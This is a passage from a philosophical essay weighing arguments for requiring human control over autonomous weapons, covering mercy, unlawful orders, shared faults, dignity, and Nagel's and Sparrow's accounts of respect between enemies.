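Shany and Shereshevsky admit that a machine that sometimes held fire against lawful targets would weaken their case. They see few signs that states plan to build one and doubt that states have much incentive to do so. They also warn that a machine built to imitate soldiers might also imitate their fear and vengefulness.

An autonomous weapon could spare people without imitating soldiers. An army could program it never to fire on people who are bathing or asleep, or on aircraft that can no longer shoot back. Enemies would learn to exploit such rules, so the rules would need exceptions, and nobody could list in advance everything that might make a soldier hesitate. But if the aim is only to spare as many people as soldiers do, the weapon could hold fire at random on, say, 5 of every 100 occasions. Someone who still objects cares about more than the number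 of deaths. They may object that the wrong people survive, since soldiers tend to spare those who pose little threat. Or they may object that nobody showed the survivors mercy, which is an intrinsic reason to require human control.

Soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, not just a liberty. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a superior's order does not excuse a soldier who carries out a manifestly unlawful act. Machines might be good at refusing such orders, because software like Arkin's, which blocks attacks that break its rules, has no fear of a court martial or of other soldiers' contempt.

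However, the government that might give the unlawful order would probably also control the software, including the override in Arkin's design. A ruler who wants to massacre protesters with soldiers needs many people to cooperate, while one who has machines may need only a few engineers to change the software's rules. A legislature, a court or the manufacturer could hold the authority to change them instead. That would protect the rules from the ruler, but few governments would accept an outside body having power over their army during a war.

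No government is likely to program its weapons not to fight in an unjust war. Soldiers can refuse to fight in one, though they may be punished for it. Zając grants that replacing soldiers with machines would remove this barrier to unjust wars, and he calls the machines' complete obedience a valid concern because of its possible effects on world peace and the spread of authoritarian rule. He treats this as a concern about consequences rather than dignity, which seems right.

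### The cost of starting a war

Heyns notes that lawyers judge attacks one at a time, so they can miss an effect that appears only across thousands of attacks, such as the increase in wars that Sparrow expects. Heyns has a similar worry about a slower effect. People who have lived through war have often worked to prevent the next one, and he expects fewer to do so once machines do the killing.

Evidence for the prediction is hard to obtain because, as Leveringhaus points out, nobody can observe how history would have gone without a given weapon. Nobody can tell, for instance, whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought after 1945 if neither had had nuclear weapons. He also says that an increase in wars would not settle the moral question, because some of the additional wars might be just.

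He is more worried about small, secret attacks. An autonomous aircraft that needs no radio link could enter a country unnoticed, destroy a laboratory and leave. The American campaign of drone strikes against suspected terrorists is evidence that a state facing little risk to its own side can use force often and covertly, with little public scrutiny, though it does not show that drones caused the policy. The campaign also supports Sparrow's point that human control of individual strikes does not solve the problem. Requiring a legislative vote before an attack, or publication afterwards, would address it more directly.

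### One fault in every machine

Soldiers make different mistakes from one another, but a thousand machines running the same software can all make the same mistake. A low average error rate doesn't rule this out. For example, a fleet might carry out 1,000 strikes a day and make no mistakes on 99 days out of 100. On the remaining day, an unusual condition such as a type of glare confuses every sensor, and each strike kills a civilian. Over the 100 days, the fleet wrongly kills 1,000 civilians, or 1 per 100 strikes. If soldiers wrongly killed 3 per 100 strikes, they would kill 3,000 over the same period, but only about 30 on any one day.

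The machines still cause fewer wrongful deaths over the whole period. But they are worse if 1,000 wrongful deaths in a single day are worse than the same number spread over months, perhaps because so many deaths at once could destroy a town or provoke a wider war. Testing might also miss the fault if the glare never occurred during the trials, and the true error rate would then be higher than the army believed.

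Leveringhaus raises a related worry, that a fully armed system can do far more damage than any single soldier. He supports it with imagined cases rather than recorded incidents. In one, a child throws a rock and a robot learns that children are threats. If robots share what they learn, this lesson would reach all of them. But so would the correction, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers unit by unit.

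A person who approved each strike could catch a shared fault if they had information from a source other than the faulty sensor. Supervising the whole fleet may work nearly as well. A supervisor who noticed the pattern after 50 strikes and grounded the machines would prevent the other 950. The supervisor would need a working way to recall them, however, and Leveringhaus doubts that anyone yet knows how to regain control of, for example, an autonomous submarine at an undisclosed position on the high seas.

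### Fewer people who can say no

Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them. Machines would reduce that need, and with it the number of people who could refuse. Zając warns of the danger of obedient machines under authoritarian rule but gives no cases. He does mention, following Walzer, that in the First World War the habit of sparing enemies who posed no immediate threat was likely to grow into an unspoken local truce. This is some evidence that ordinary soldiers can limit a war their commanders want to continue. Nolan's view that most soldiers conform is evidence on the other side, as is the long record of armies that served dictators.

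Requiring a human to approve every strike would do little to spread this power. If each operator approved 80 targets an hour, 100 operators could approve 8,000, and a ruler could choose those 100 for their loyalty. Having many operators who are free to refuse without ruinous punishment would help more.

### Which reasons survive the more accurate machine

Better aim alone would not fully remove any of these reasons. The table shows that they differ in what else would remove them and in how far they support human control of each strike.

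| Reason | After machines aim better | Would human control of each strike help? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers spare some lawful targets | Survives, unless machines hold fire as often and as well | Yes, if the operator can see the person and has time |
| Soldiers refuse unlawful orders | Lapses only if the machine refuses as reliably and its owner cannot change the rules | Yes, if operators are free to refuse |
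| Wars become easier to start | Survives | Hardly |
| One fault affects every machine | Lapses as a worry about average harm, survives as a worry about disasters | Partly, though fleet-wide supervision may do as well |
| Power rests with fewer people | Survives | Only with many independent operators |

The best instrumental reasons for having a person decide whether to fire are that people may show mercy or refuse orders. The strength of both reasons depends on how often people actually hold back, and if autonomous weapons saved enough civilian lives, that would outweigh them.

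## The dignity of the person who is killed

Human control may save lives because people sometimes show mercy or refuse orders, but a good enough machine might save more. Opponents of autonomous weapons who want an objection that would hold even if the machines improved usually appeal to human dignity. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer point out that anyone who relies on the rule of distinction has to accept autonomous weapons that can tell civilians from combatants. They would put dignity first, since it also applies to enemy soldiers.

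People who appeal to dignity make several different claims. They argue that the machine treats its target as an object, that nobody considers the target's individual case, or that the target has no one to plead with. Some add that the people on whose behalf the machine kills lose some of their own dignity.

### Several meanings of dignity

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, distinguishes inherent dignity, which every human being has equally and cannot lose, from kinds that come in degrees, such as the dignity of high rank or admirable conduct. This distinction explains how people can say both that concentration camp guards robbed prisoners of their dignity and that nobody could take it away. The guards destroyed a kind of dignity that comes in degrees while disregarding the prisoners' inherent dignity. An autonomous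 weapon cannot destroy inherent dignity either, so the objection must be that whoever uses the weapon fails to treat the target as inherent dignity requires.

People disagree about what dignity requires. Sharkey reports the views of the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom she calls the main critic of the dignity argument. He ties dignity to a few individual rights: freedom from severe humiliation, some freedom of action, help in severe need, a minimum quality of life, and protection from being a mere means to other people's ends. He objects to using the word for the whole of morality, because then every wrong would violate dignity and the word would add nothing.

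Birnbacher thinks that autonomous weapons threaten the dignity of civilians more than that of soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Civilians living under unpredictable machines could suffer dread as severe as the mental pain of torture. But drones and remotely controlled missiles can cause the same dread. In the test case, civilians would be safer with the machine than with soldiers, although they might still fear the machine more.

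His treatment of soldiers is too quick, since conscripts often cannot opt out. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025), a survey of the arguments on both sides, adds that if dignity is the intrinsic worth of every human being, soldiers have it too.

Sharkey's main objection to relying on dignity is that people do not agree on what it means. She also argues that autonomous weapons are not the only weapons that violate it. Someone could hold that all war violates dignity, or that any weapon that causes extreme suffering does, such as a chemical weapon. Only the view that a machine which cannot value life must not take it is specific to autonomous weapons. Sharkey supports a ban, but for both reasons she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. The philosopher Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, makes the point about other weapons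 more formally. Supporters of a ban need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity, but they have not agreed on one.

This test is too strict. An argument against torture doesn't fail just because it also applies to slavery. Similarly, an argument against autonomous weapons can apply to landmines, which also strike without anyone choosing the victim, and still be sound. Artillery, cruise missiles and high-altitude bombing make a better test, because people decide on those attacks. If an argument also rules them out, human control doesn't remove the wrong it identifies, so the argument gives no reason to require human control.

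### The target as an object

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argued in 2013 that it is wrong to treat a rational being as a mere object, and that anyone who programs a machine to kill a human does this. They accept that when a machine kills someone by accident, no one has insulted the victim in this way. Perišić reports that they compare autonomous weapons to a mousetrap, which kills anything that has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way.

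Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, starts from Immanuel Kant's rule that people must never treat humanity merely as a means, but always also as an end. She distinguishes relative ends, things people happen to want and could replace with an equivalent, from objective ends, whose worth has no equivalent. Rational beings are objective ends, and this worth is their dignity. An army that uses an autonomous weapon aims to kill an enemy in the hope of preventing harm to others. Ulgen counts this aim as a relative end, so on her account the army destroys an irreplaceable person for a replaceable end. She adds that replacing soldiers with machines raises the soldiers' dignity above that of their targets, when the two should be equal.

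Both parts of her argument apply far beyond autonomous weapons. A rifleman also kills in the hope of preventing harm to others. The hierarchy exists whenever one side can kill from safety, as missile crews and high-altitude bombers do, and Ulgen herself includes remote pilots. Someone could accept these implications and reject all killing in war, or all killing at a distance, but neither position is a reason to require human control.

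The philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop (2018), writing on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, objects to the whole appeal to dignity. She argues that if dignity is a value that comes from people's ability to make their own choices, any weapon that kills them is incompatible with it. She has found no explanation of why an autonomous weapon is worse in this respect than a drone or an air strike. A defender could fairly reply that disregarding someone's worth is the wrong, and that this is different from ending their ability to choose. But the defender would still have to explain how a bomber crew takes a person's worth into account in a way that a machine does not.

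Pop also considers dignity as high rank, which would make being killed by a lower being an insult. She finds this hard to believe because it implies that a virus violates the dignity of the people it kills. But viruses usually infect people without anyone sending them. A ruler who throws a prisoner to the lions degrades him in a way that a chance attack by a lion does not, and a commander who sends a machine is more like the ruler. Pop's other objection is harder to answer. Defenders of this view must explain, not just assume, why an artificially intelligent machine would always rank below a human.

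Kahn gives an example that might support the object argument. A university buys a derelict building full of disease-carrying vermin and sends in a robot to exterminate them. Few people would mind, but many would object to sending a similar robot after human beings, because it seems to treat them as pests. However, workers sent in with poison would treat the animals as pests too. The contempt comes from the purpose of the operation, whether a person or a robot decides which animal dies. Soldiers can have the same contempt for an enemy, so human control does not rule it out.

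### A slow death and a quick one

Suppose a pilot picks out an enemy soldier and burns him to death with napalm, while elsewhere a machine selects a soldier and kills him instantly with one shot. *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (Lim, 2019) quotes Michael Horowitz, who asked why the machine's victim should have the worse death.

The napalm death is clearly a less dignified way to die. Bernhard Koch, an ethicist at the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg, makes the related point in Ethik und Militär's *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* that a weapon that killed at once might cause fewer violations of dignity, since imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly, reduced to their bodily functions.

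Renic and Schwarz, who also argued with Heller about accuracy, reply that the problem lies in how the targeting happens, not in what it does to the body (2023, quoted in Haiden 2025, *Non-conscious on conscious violence*). This distinction is sound. A state that painlessly executes a man without trial wrongs him in a way that it does not wrong a man who dies in agony after a fair trial. But the lack of a human decision and the infliction of suffering are separate wrongs, and the first need not be worse, so someone who objects to both could reasonably prefer an autonomous weapon to napalm.

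A fairer comparison keeps the death the same, as Heyns does with his missile, and changes only who or what chose to launch it. Birnbacher, quoted by Lim, thinks that who or what made the choice is "a matter of indifference" to the victims. Lim rejects much of the dignity argument but is not convinced by this point. He mentions *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who does not know that his life is a television programme. The man feels no humiliation, yet the programme arguably humiliates him. Haiden adds the examples of a desecrated corpse and a partner who never discovers an infidelity. These examples show that people can suffer an indignity without feeling it, but they do not show that a machine's decision to kill is an indignity.

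### No one to appeal to

Heyns objects that a machine's target cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. He concedes that modern war rarely gives anyone a real chance to do so, but says it has never completely ruled out the hope. Once machines may lawfully kill, everyone has to live knowing that a machine might select them and that pleading would be useless. He thinks this affects people's dignity even before any attack.

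Saxton (2016) replies in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?* that compassion towards an enemy in war is praiseworthy but not morally required. This does not fully answer Heyns, because a person can have a right to ask for something without a right to receive it. For example, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives anyone sentenced to death the right to seek a pardon, which the state may refuse.

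Comparison with other weapons raises a stronger objection. Soldiers under an artillery barrage cannot appeal to gunners miles away, and people in a building cannot appeal to the crew that launched a cruise missile at it. Saxton asks whether the infantrymen who died under machine-gun fire in the First World War died with much more dignity than the victims of an autonomous machine gun would. If being unable to appeal made a killing undignified, killings with these weapons would be undignified even under human control.

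The objection is stronger at close range. A machine that searches a house replaces soldiers who would have seen and heard the people inside. Those people would regain the chance to plead if an operator could see and hear them through the machine's sensors and had time to respond. People targeted by artillery already have no chance to plead, so they do not lose it when machines replace artillery.

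### The dignity of those who use the machine

Heyns also thinks that dignity includes the ability to make moral choices and take responsibility for them. A machine that replaces human decisions could take this ability away from the people in whose name it kills. According to Perišić, Saxon (2016) objects in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* to people delegating complex value judgements to machines. He too moves away from the claim that the weapons violate their victims' dignity.

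This version distinguishes autonomous weapons from artillery because, with artillery, gunners and their commanders still make the choice. But sending a machine to kill is also a moral choice, and the commander who makes it can take responsibility. Ordinary citizens do not choose individual targets with either weapon.

If soldiers carry out the strikes instead of the more accurate machine, two more civilians die wrongfully in every 100. People who insist on using soldiers for the sake of their own dignity are asking others to die for it. Their dignity seems a weak ground for human control, even if delegation does harm them in some way.

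### Individual consideration and the mandatory death penalty

In a stronger argument, Heyns says that each person is a separate and irreplaceable individual, so anyone who decides to kill must consider whether it is necessary in the particular case. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody does this, because the programmer and the person who activates the weapon decide in advance, about situations they can only imagine. The weapon therefore kills people without the consideration they are due, even if it hits only lawful targets.

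Heyns compares this with the mandatory death penalty, which judges must impose on every defendant who meets certain criteria. He notes that many regard it as a violation of the right to life, even if the law may allow the death penalty in some cases, because the judge cannot consider whether another punishment would be enough. He finds the same fault in a German law on shooting down hijacked aircraft, which the country's constitutional court struck down.

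The comparison explains why the objection does not depend on accuracy. A mandatory death penalty would still be objectionable even if courts made no mistakes and executed only guilty people. Heyns extends the point to computers that act as judges. Even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a human judge's, he thinks people would still believe that computers cannot dispense justice.

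A judge who could impose a death sentence has the defendant in custody and can choose prison instead. An enemy soldier may still be dangerous, and the law of war allows attackers to kill him because he belongs to the enemy's forces, whatever he has done as an individual. Someone deciding whether to kill him therefore considers only whether it is necessary to do so now, not his guilt or mitigating facts such as an unhappy childhood.

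Artillery raises a harder problem. Gunners who shell a trench do not consider each man in it. If every victim must be considered individually, the argument rules out most artillery and bombing, whoever controls them. Heyns requires only deliberation somewhere in the decisions that lead to an attack, not necessarily each time a weapon fires. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a trench she has just observed also deliberates about the attack, so some autonomous weapons meet this weaker requirement.

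Heyns can accept this result, because he objects only to full autonomy. A mandatory sentence is wrong because legislators decide about a whole category of people before the facts of any case exist. A commander does much the same if she sends a machine to hunt enemy fighters across a province for a month, and so does a soldier who lays a mine that will stay in a field for years. A crew that launches a cruise missile at a particular building does not, because they know what they are attacking and roughly when. The difference is one of degree, with hard cases in between, but it separates weapons in a way that the object argument cannot.

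Machines might also be able to consider individual cases. The military agents that Davidovic describes would search for signs that a truck held a hostage, and could examine each target more closely than gunners can. If considering a case only means taking account of its particular facts, machines can do it. Heyns would deny that this is enough, because a machine does not understand the importance of a life or what it means to end it.

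### Whether the killer must understand

Lim tests one account of what the machine lacks, on which a killer without emotions cannot grasp how serious killing is, so the killing is disrespectful and therefore wrong. He first replies with Birnbacher's point about indifference, though he has doubts about it. His second reply is that many soldiers also lack the right feelings, at least in the heat of battle, so the argument would prohibit them too.

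His third reply is that emotion can itself lead to disrespectful killing. A soldier desperate to survive may see the enemy as little more than an obstacle. Lim also quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett on an American helicopter gunner in Iraq in 2007 who mistook a journalist's camera for a gun. Barrett thinks strong feeling may have made the camera look threatening. Finally, Lim sees no reason in principle why only biological brains could have emotions. Animals with very different brains can apparently feel pain, so perhaps machines could have feelings too.

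The second reply is the most effective. Heyns tries to answer it by saying that some humans lack an understanding of life's importance, whereas machines by their nature always lack it. But if a soldier has the capacity for that understanding and doesn't use it, the capacity seems to do nothing for the person he shoots. The last reply doesn't show that it is permissible for machines without emotions to kill, but if Lim is right, the objection is contingent after all.

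Haiden thinks Heyns's objection to machines killing people depends on consciousness rather than emotion or thought. He suspects that Heyns would still object to a machine that reasoned carefully about human life and accepted its own destruction to protect it. Such a machine would lack consciousness, meaning there would be nothing it is like to be that machine. Haiden draws on the philosopher Kriegel to explain why this could matter. A conscious person has his own point of view and is not a background character in other people's lives, and a machine cannot appreciate this as another conscious being can.

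Haiden restates the argument in this form but rejects its conclusion. He thinks the most promising claim is that sending non-conscious agents to kill conscious beings undermines norms that matter to people. But he denies that every such killing therefore violates dignity, because people would first have to settle how to express respect for conscious life.

Koch asks less of the killer, who should at least be aware of killing a human being. He requires this because killing is final and does not benefit the person who dies. A machine without consciousness has no such awareness, and for it killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones. Koch has no objection to a robot removing an appendix if it does so more safely than a surgeon. He would probably also accept a robot seal that comforts dementia patients, even though it deceives them, because the deception is temporary and for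 their benefit.

This requirement avoids Lim's objection about soldiers. A terrified soldier who feels no respect for the enemy still knows that he is shooting at people, and so do gunners and bomber crews who never see their targets. But the commander who activates an autonomous weapon also knows that it may kill people. If she counts as the killer, she meets the requirement. Koch's best answer is that she uses a technology that bypasses the recognition of the victim as a human being. That answer is convincing when the machine fights long after she launched it, in a place she has never studied, because there may be nobody who knows that an attack is taking place. It is much less convincing when she sends the machine against soldiers whose position she has just observed.

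Koch admits that his argument rests on intuition and "probably stands on shaky ground". He advises campaigners to give weight to other arguments, especially those about security. He also warns against the popular complaint that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points, because other military systems do the same, and the armies that use those systems will not agree that they violate dignity.

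### Dignity and the more accurate machine

Kahn argues that civilians' dignity can count in favour of autonomous weapons. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. Her soldiers are likely to attack civilians, while an advanced machine would distinguish civilians from combatants much more reliably. Kahn thinks that she may use the machine, and that she must use it if taking the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians' dignity. In his last case, well-behaved soldiers are available, but the machine is still more accurate. He concludes that dignity requires her to use it unless something else counts against it.

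Kahn accepts, for the sake of argument, that killing enemy soldiers by machine expresses contempt for them. He distinguishes basic violations of dignity, such as torture and enslavement, which damage people's ability to direct their own lives, from less serious ones, such as some forms of bigotry. He counts failing to protect civilians as well as possible as a basic violation, and contempt for combatants as a less serious one. Since he holds that preventing basic violations comes first, he favors using machines if they protect civilians better.

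Kahn's ranking is open to doubt. Kahn calls contempt for combatants less serious because it does not limit what they can do with their lives any more than the killing already does. By that standard, a soldier who laughed while killing lawful targets for sport would also commit only a minor violation. And not every mistaken killing of a civilian shows a lack of respect, since a careful soldier can make an honest error. Still, Kahn is right that a commander who turns down the more accurate machine must justify that choice to the civilians in a way that takes their dignity seriously.

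The best candidate for such a reason combines Heyns's demand for consideration with Koch's minimum of awareness. On this view, someone who understands that people will die must decide on the attack, knowing the situation in which they will die. Better aim does not meet this demand, so the demand still applies to the more accurate machine. Gunners and bomber crews can meet it, so it gives a reason to require human control in particular. But it does not require a person to choose each target. The commander could study an enemy position, send the machine against it that morning, and let the machine select which of the soldiers there to attack. She could not then leave it to search the countryside for other soldiers.

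## Respect between enemies and who does the killing

Building on an older essay about the Vietnam War, Sparrow argues that anyone who kills in war must stand in a certain relation to the person who dies, and that a machine cannot, however accurate it is. It therefore matters to his argument who does the killing when a commander sends a machine against an enemy position and the machine picks which soldiers to shoot. It isn't obvious whether she kills them or the machine does.

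### Nagel on hostility

In *War and Massacre*, Thomas Nagel (1972) tried to explain why some acts are wrong in war even when they would bring victory sooner. He began with ordinary quarrels. A passenger who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but he shouldn't mock the driver's accent or flatten one of his tyres, because neither is relevant to the dispute. Nagel concluded that hostility is a relation between persons, and that something about its target must justify it. Whatever people intentionally do to someone must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude to him, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object.

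Killing can meet this condition. A machine-gunner who fires at a man throwing grenades at his post is responding directly to the threat the man poses. If the gunner instead shot the man's wife and children, who are standing nearby, to distract him, he would be using them as a means. Nagel thought the bombing of Hiroshima also used people as a means, on a larger scale. He tentatively proposed asking what an attacker could say to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could say, "It's either you or me," but nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender.

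Nagel derived two limits on war from this principle. The first is that soldiers may not attack civilians, because civilians pose no threat that would justify it. Moral guilt is irrelevant, so soldiers may kill a blameless conscript who is driving a tank at them, but not a wicked hairdresser who supports the war. The second limits the means soldiers may use. Flamethrowers and expanding bullets do far more than stop a soldier from fighting, so in Nagel's view they attack the man and not the soldier.

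### The missing relation

Sparrow argues that this relation also underlies the rules of distinction and proportionality. An attacker who asks whether a person might have a right not to be attacked already acknowledges that person's humanity. When a machine selects the target, nobody asks this question, and in a fundamental sense, Sparrow writes, "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live. Greater accuracy would not change this, because a machine could distinguish soldiers from civilians perfectly without having any attitude toward either.

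Nagel may not support such a strong conclusion. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, read him as mainly concerned with the person under attack. On their reading, an attack respects someone if it responds to something they have chosen to do, such as taking up arms, and not to their ethnicity or where they happen to be. A sophisticated machine could make that distinction. They add that Nagel, writing in 1972, must have assumed that a human would be choosing the targets.

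Nagel's wording partly supports Sparrow, since only a being that has attitudes can express them. But the attitude could belong to the person who sent the machine.

### Tool or agent

Sparrow raises this difficulty in his own argument. If the robot is a tool, the officer who launches it is the killer, and the relation of respect could hold between her and the people she means to kill. She doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, there is not even a fact yet about whom it will kill. If respect is possible with these weapons, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it would be impossible with a robot. He notes that the comparison may instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

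At the other extreme, if the machine were a full moral agent, the relation of respect might hold between the machine and its target. Sparrow's argument therefore works only if the machine has enough agency that its choices are no longer the commander's, but too little to respect anyone.

He thinks such machines are possible. People who praise autonomous weapons for making complex decisions without human input cannot easily also claim that the weapons merely carry out a commander's intentions. In 2007 he argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if such a machine committed a war crime, because its designers and commander could not have predicted the act and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He now adds that if this is right, it is implausible that the commander acknowledges the humanity of the people the machine kills. But he concedes that the argument about blame is controversial,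 and that some of the weapons in development probably have no agency. His objection to those weapons relies on his claim about what people widely understand as disrespectful.

Simpson and Müller (2016) deny in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that a robot's partial agency removes the commander's responsibility. Child soldiers also have some capacity to choose, but not enough to bear full responsibility. Yet Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. This is a good answer about blame, but it doesn't quite settle the question of respect, because a commander can be responsible for the deaths of people she never thought about.

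Michael Robillard also defends a version of the view that the machine is a tool. As Skerker and colleagues report his argument, an autonomous weapon makes no genuine decisions. It acts on conditional orders that people programmed into it, so he holds its designers responsible for the deaths. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who decide to use a weapon, not with its designers. Otherwise, enemy soldiers might be entitled to kill an elderly engineer for helping to design an aircraft thirty years earlier. This objection counts against treating the designer as the killer, but not against treating the commander, who puts the programmed orders into effect, as the killer.

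According to Arandjelović's *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, Susanne Burri puts the commander at the centre. On her view, the machine need not be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious commander sends it only where it can recognise the conditions that make an attack permissible. Burri accepts that someone able to reason would show disrespect by killing without the right reasons, but she denies that this applies to a thing that cannot reason. That seems right about the machine, which can no more disrespect someone than a falling rock can. But the person who deploys it may still show disrespect, as someone who pushes a rock off a cliff can.

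Nagel's principle applies to the commander's own attitude, which she must be able to justify by pointing to something about the people she attacks. If she has watched a unit firing from a ridge and sends an autonomous weapon against it, she can answer, as a gunner could, that they are shooting at us. If she sends the weapon to hunt across a province for a month, she cannot give such an answer, because no human being ever judges that a particular person poses a threat. Nagel's principle therefore draws much the same line between weapons as Heyns's demand for individual consideration.

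Having a person approve each strike does not guarantee the relation either. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in The Strategy Bridge, suggests that people who act on a computer's recommendations maintain respect for those affected, insofar as they still make the decision. But a reviewer who approves a target every 45 seconds may be taking part in what Nagel called "a purely bureaucratic operation", with no attitude toward the person on the screen.

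### Whether sparing civilians shows more respect

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, reject the distinction between autonomous weapons and weapons that armies already accept. They also argue that respect can be a reason to use autonomous weapons. If an army may send soldiers on a mission, and a machine would probably kill fewer civilians, sending the machine is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect. Skerker and colleagues connect this reply to Nagel, who condemned attacking an enemy through the lives of his countrymen, which an army that avoids all civilian casualties cannot be doing.

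According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow replied in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) that counting the civilians a machine spares is not enough to show that it respects the people it targets. He regards some weapons as evil in themselves, even if an army could use them within the rule of distinction. An army could, for example, lay anti-personnel mines around a base and fence off the marked minefield from civilians. He objects that robots fail to acknowledge the humanity of their targets and make war more horrible. Skerker and colleagues respond that other weapons regarded as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do.

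Sparrow is right that respect for one group cannot replace respect for another. An army that took great care to spare civilians would still wrong its prisoners if it tortured them. But Nagel's question about what an attacker could say to the victim also applies to the extra civilians who would die if a commander rejected the more accurate machine.

Nagel held that people must avoid committing murder, not that they must prevent as many murders as they can, so saving civilians, however many, could not justify an attack that was absolutely forbidden. But this supports Sparrow's argument only if using the machine against soldiers is itself forbidden, and the commander who sends it against the unit on the ridge seems able to meet Nagel's condition.

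### An agreement between combatants

Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow noticed a real wrong but misidentified its source. They begin instead by asking why a soldier who kills an enemy in battle doesn't violate the enemy's right to life.

Their answer starts with a duty everyone has to support just institutions, because those institutions protect other people's rights. This duty includes giving up certain claims against officials who do their jobs properly, so a police officer who follows the rules can arrest a suspect without wronging him. The duty extends to other countries' institutions, so a tourist must obey the local police. In war, it requires soldiers to give up their claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war and serve a basically just state. In return, they gain permission to attack those enemies. A person who enlists accepts these terms as part of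 the role, even though nobody signs an agreement to them.

Soldiers give up their right to life only to other soldiers, and only to beings who can have duties. If they gave it up altogether, anyone could kill them. Someone with permission to kill must be able to judge when to use it, just as a landlord with permission to evict a tenant might decide not to because the tenant fell behind on the rent through illness. Judging whether to take a life requires understanding what a life is worth. Skerker and colleagues think people learn this from their own case, by knowing that they will die and by caring about their own projects, so a machine that neither fears death nor enjoys life cannot learn it.

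An officer therefore has no permission she could pass on to the machine. Similarly, an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm, and an executive may not let his seven-year-old daughter take over a negotiation. If the officer sends the machine anyway, she breaks the agreement, and even a lawful target can resent it. Civilians can also object, because they accept the risk of incidental death only from people who will weigh their lives with proper reluctance. Using a machine that calculated the same acceptable number of deaths would still wrong them.

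On this account, unlike Heyns's, a soldier's capacity to understand the importance of life matters even when he doesn't use it. The capacity determines who can hold the permission, so a soldier has that permission even if he feels nothing when he fires, and so does a submarine officer who launches a missile. Sociopaths who enjoy killing do not, which implies that putting one in control of a weapon would be no improvement on a machine.

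A soldier who fires a rifle selects the target himself and delegates nothing to the rifle. Skerker and colleagues accept that unsophisticated autonomous weapons are also mere tools. A critic might object that any machine good enough to follow the rules of war must be a moral agent, so soldiers could give it permission after all. Skerker and colleagues reply that a soldier can err by mistaking a camera for a gun, by weighing the moral considerations badly, or by reacting too slowly despite knowing what to do. A machine could break the rules less often than soldiers do just by seeing better and reacting faster, without any grasp of morality.

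That answers the critic convincingly, because it shows that a highly capable machine need not be a moral agent. But it doesn't show that such a machine, rather than the officer, does the targeting. Skerker and colleagues need that claim too, and a machine's better eyesight and faster reactions are no evidence for it.

### Conscripts and moral equality

Skerker and colleagues limit their account to volunteers and put off the argument about conscripts. They could extend it to them, because they think the duty to support just institutions is enough to make civilians give up some claims. But that duty seems a weak basis for saying that a man the state forced to fight has given up his claim against being killed. If he hasn't, a human soldier who kills him also violates his rights, so human control would not remove the wrong. Nagel avoids this problem because he thinks the threat a conscript poses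 makes him a target, whether or not he agreed to anything.

The account also relies on the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides are equally permitted to kill and equally liable to attack, whichever side is in the right. Skerker and colleagues briefly defend this doctrine by arguing that no international authority can reliably determine which side is fighting justly. Jeff McMahan and other critics reject it. Simpson and Müller summarise these critics as holding that liability depends on factors such as whether a person poses an unjust threat, so soldiers with a just cause are not liable to attack.

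If the critics are right, the agreement doesn't determine whether killing a soldier on either side wrongs him. Soldiers defending their country against an unjust invasion have kept their right to life, so the invaders wrong them by killing them, whether they send men or machines. The invaders have lost their right to life because of what they are doing, not by permitting particular opponents to kill them, so they have no obvious complaint if a machine kills them rather than a person. A defender of human control could no longer rely on the agreement, but could still appeal to Nagel or to dignity.

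Skerker and colleagues say that they don't need the doctrine of moral equality to be true. They want to explain why many people find killing by robots repugnant, and people who believe the doctrine will react that way even if they are mistaken. That is fair for an explanation, but as a reason to require human control, the argument depends on the doctrine being true.

### Machines that lower the risk

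If agreements between soldiers depend on what benefits them, soldiers might agree to machines that made war safer. Simpson and Müller develop the case for civilians with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. The first two policies below are Lenman's.

| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Halve everyone's risk | 20 |
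| Almost eliminate the risk for 19 million, but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Eliminate the risk for 10 million and halve it for the other 10 million | 10 |

The second policy saves more lives than the first, but it sacrifices the safety of a million people for the sake of the rest. The third is unequal but leaves everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think sufficiently accurate machines resemble the third policy, because they remove one army's soldiers from danger and reduce the risk to civilians on the other side. They require that the machines put those civilians at less risk than soldiers would, and at as little risk as technology allows.

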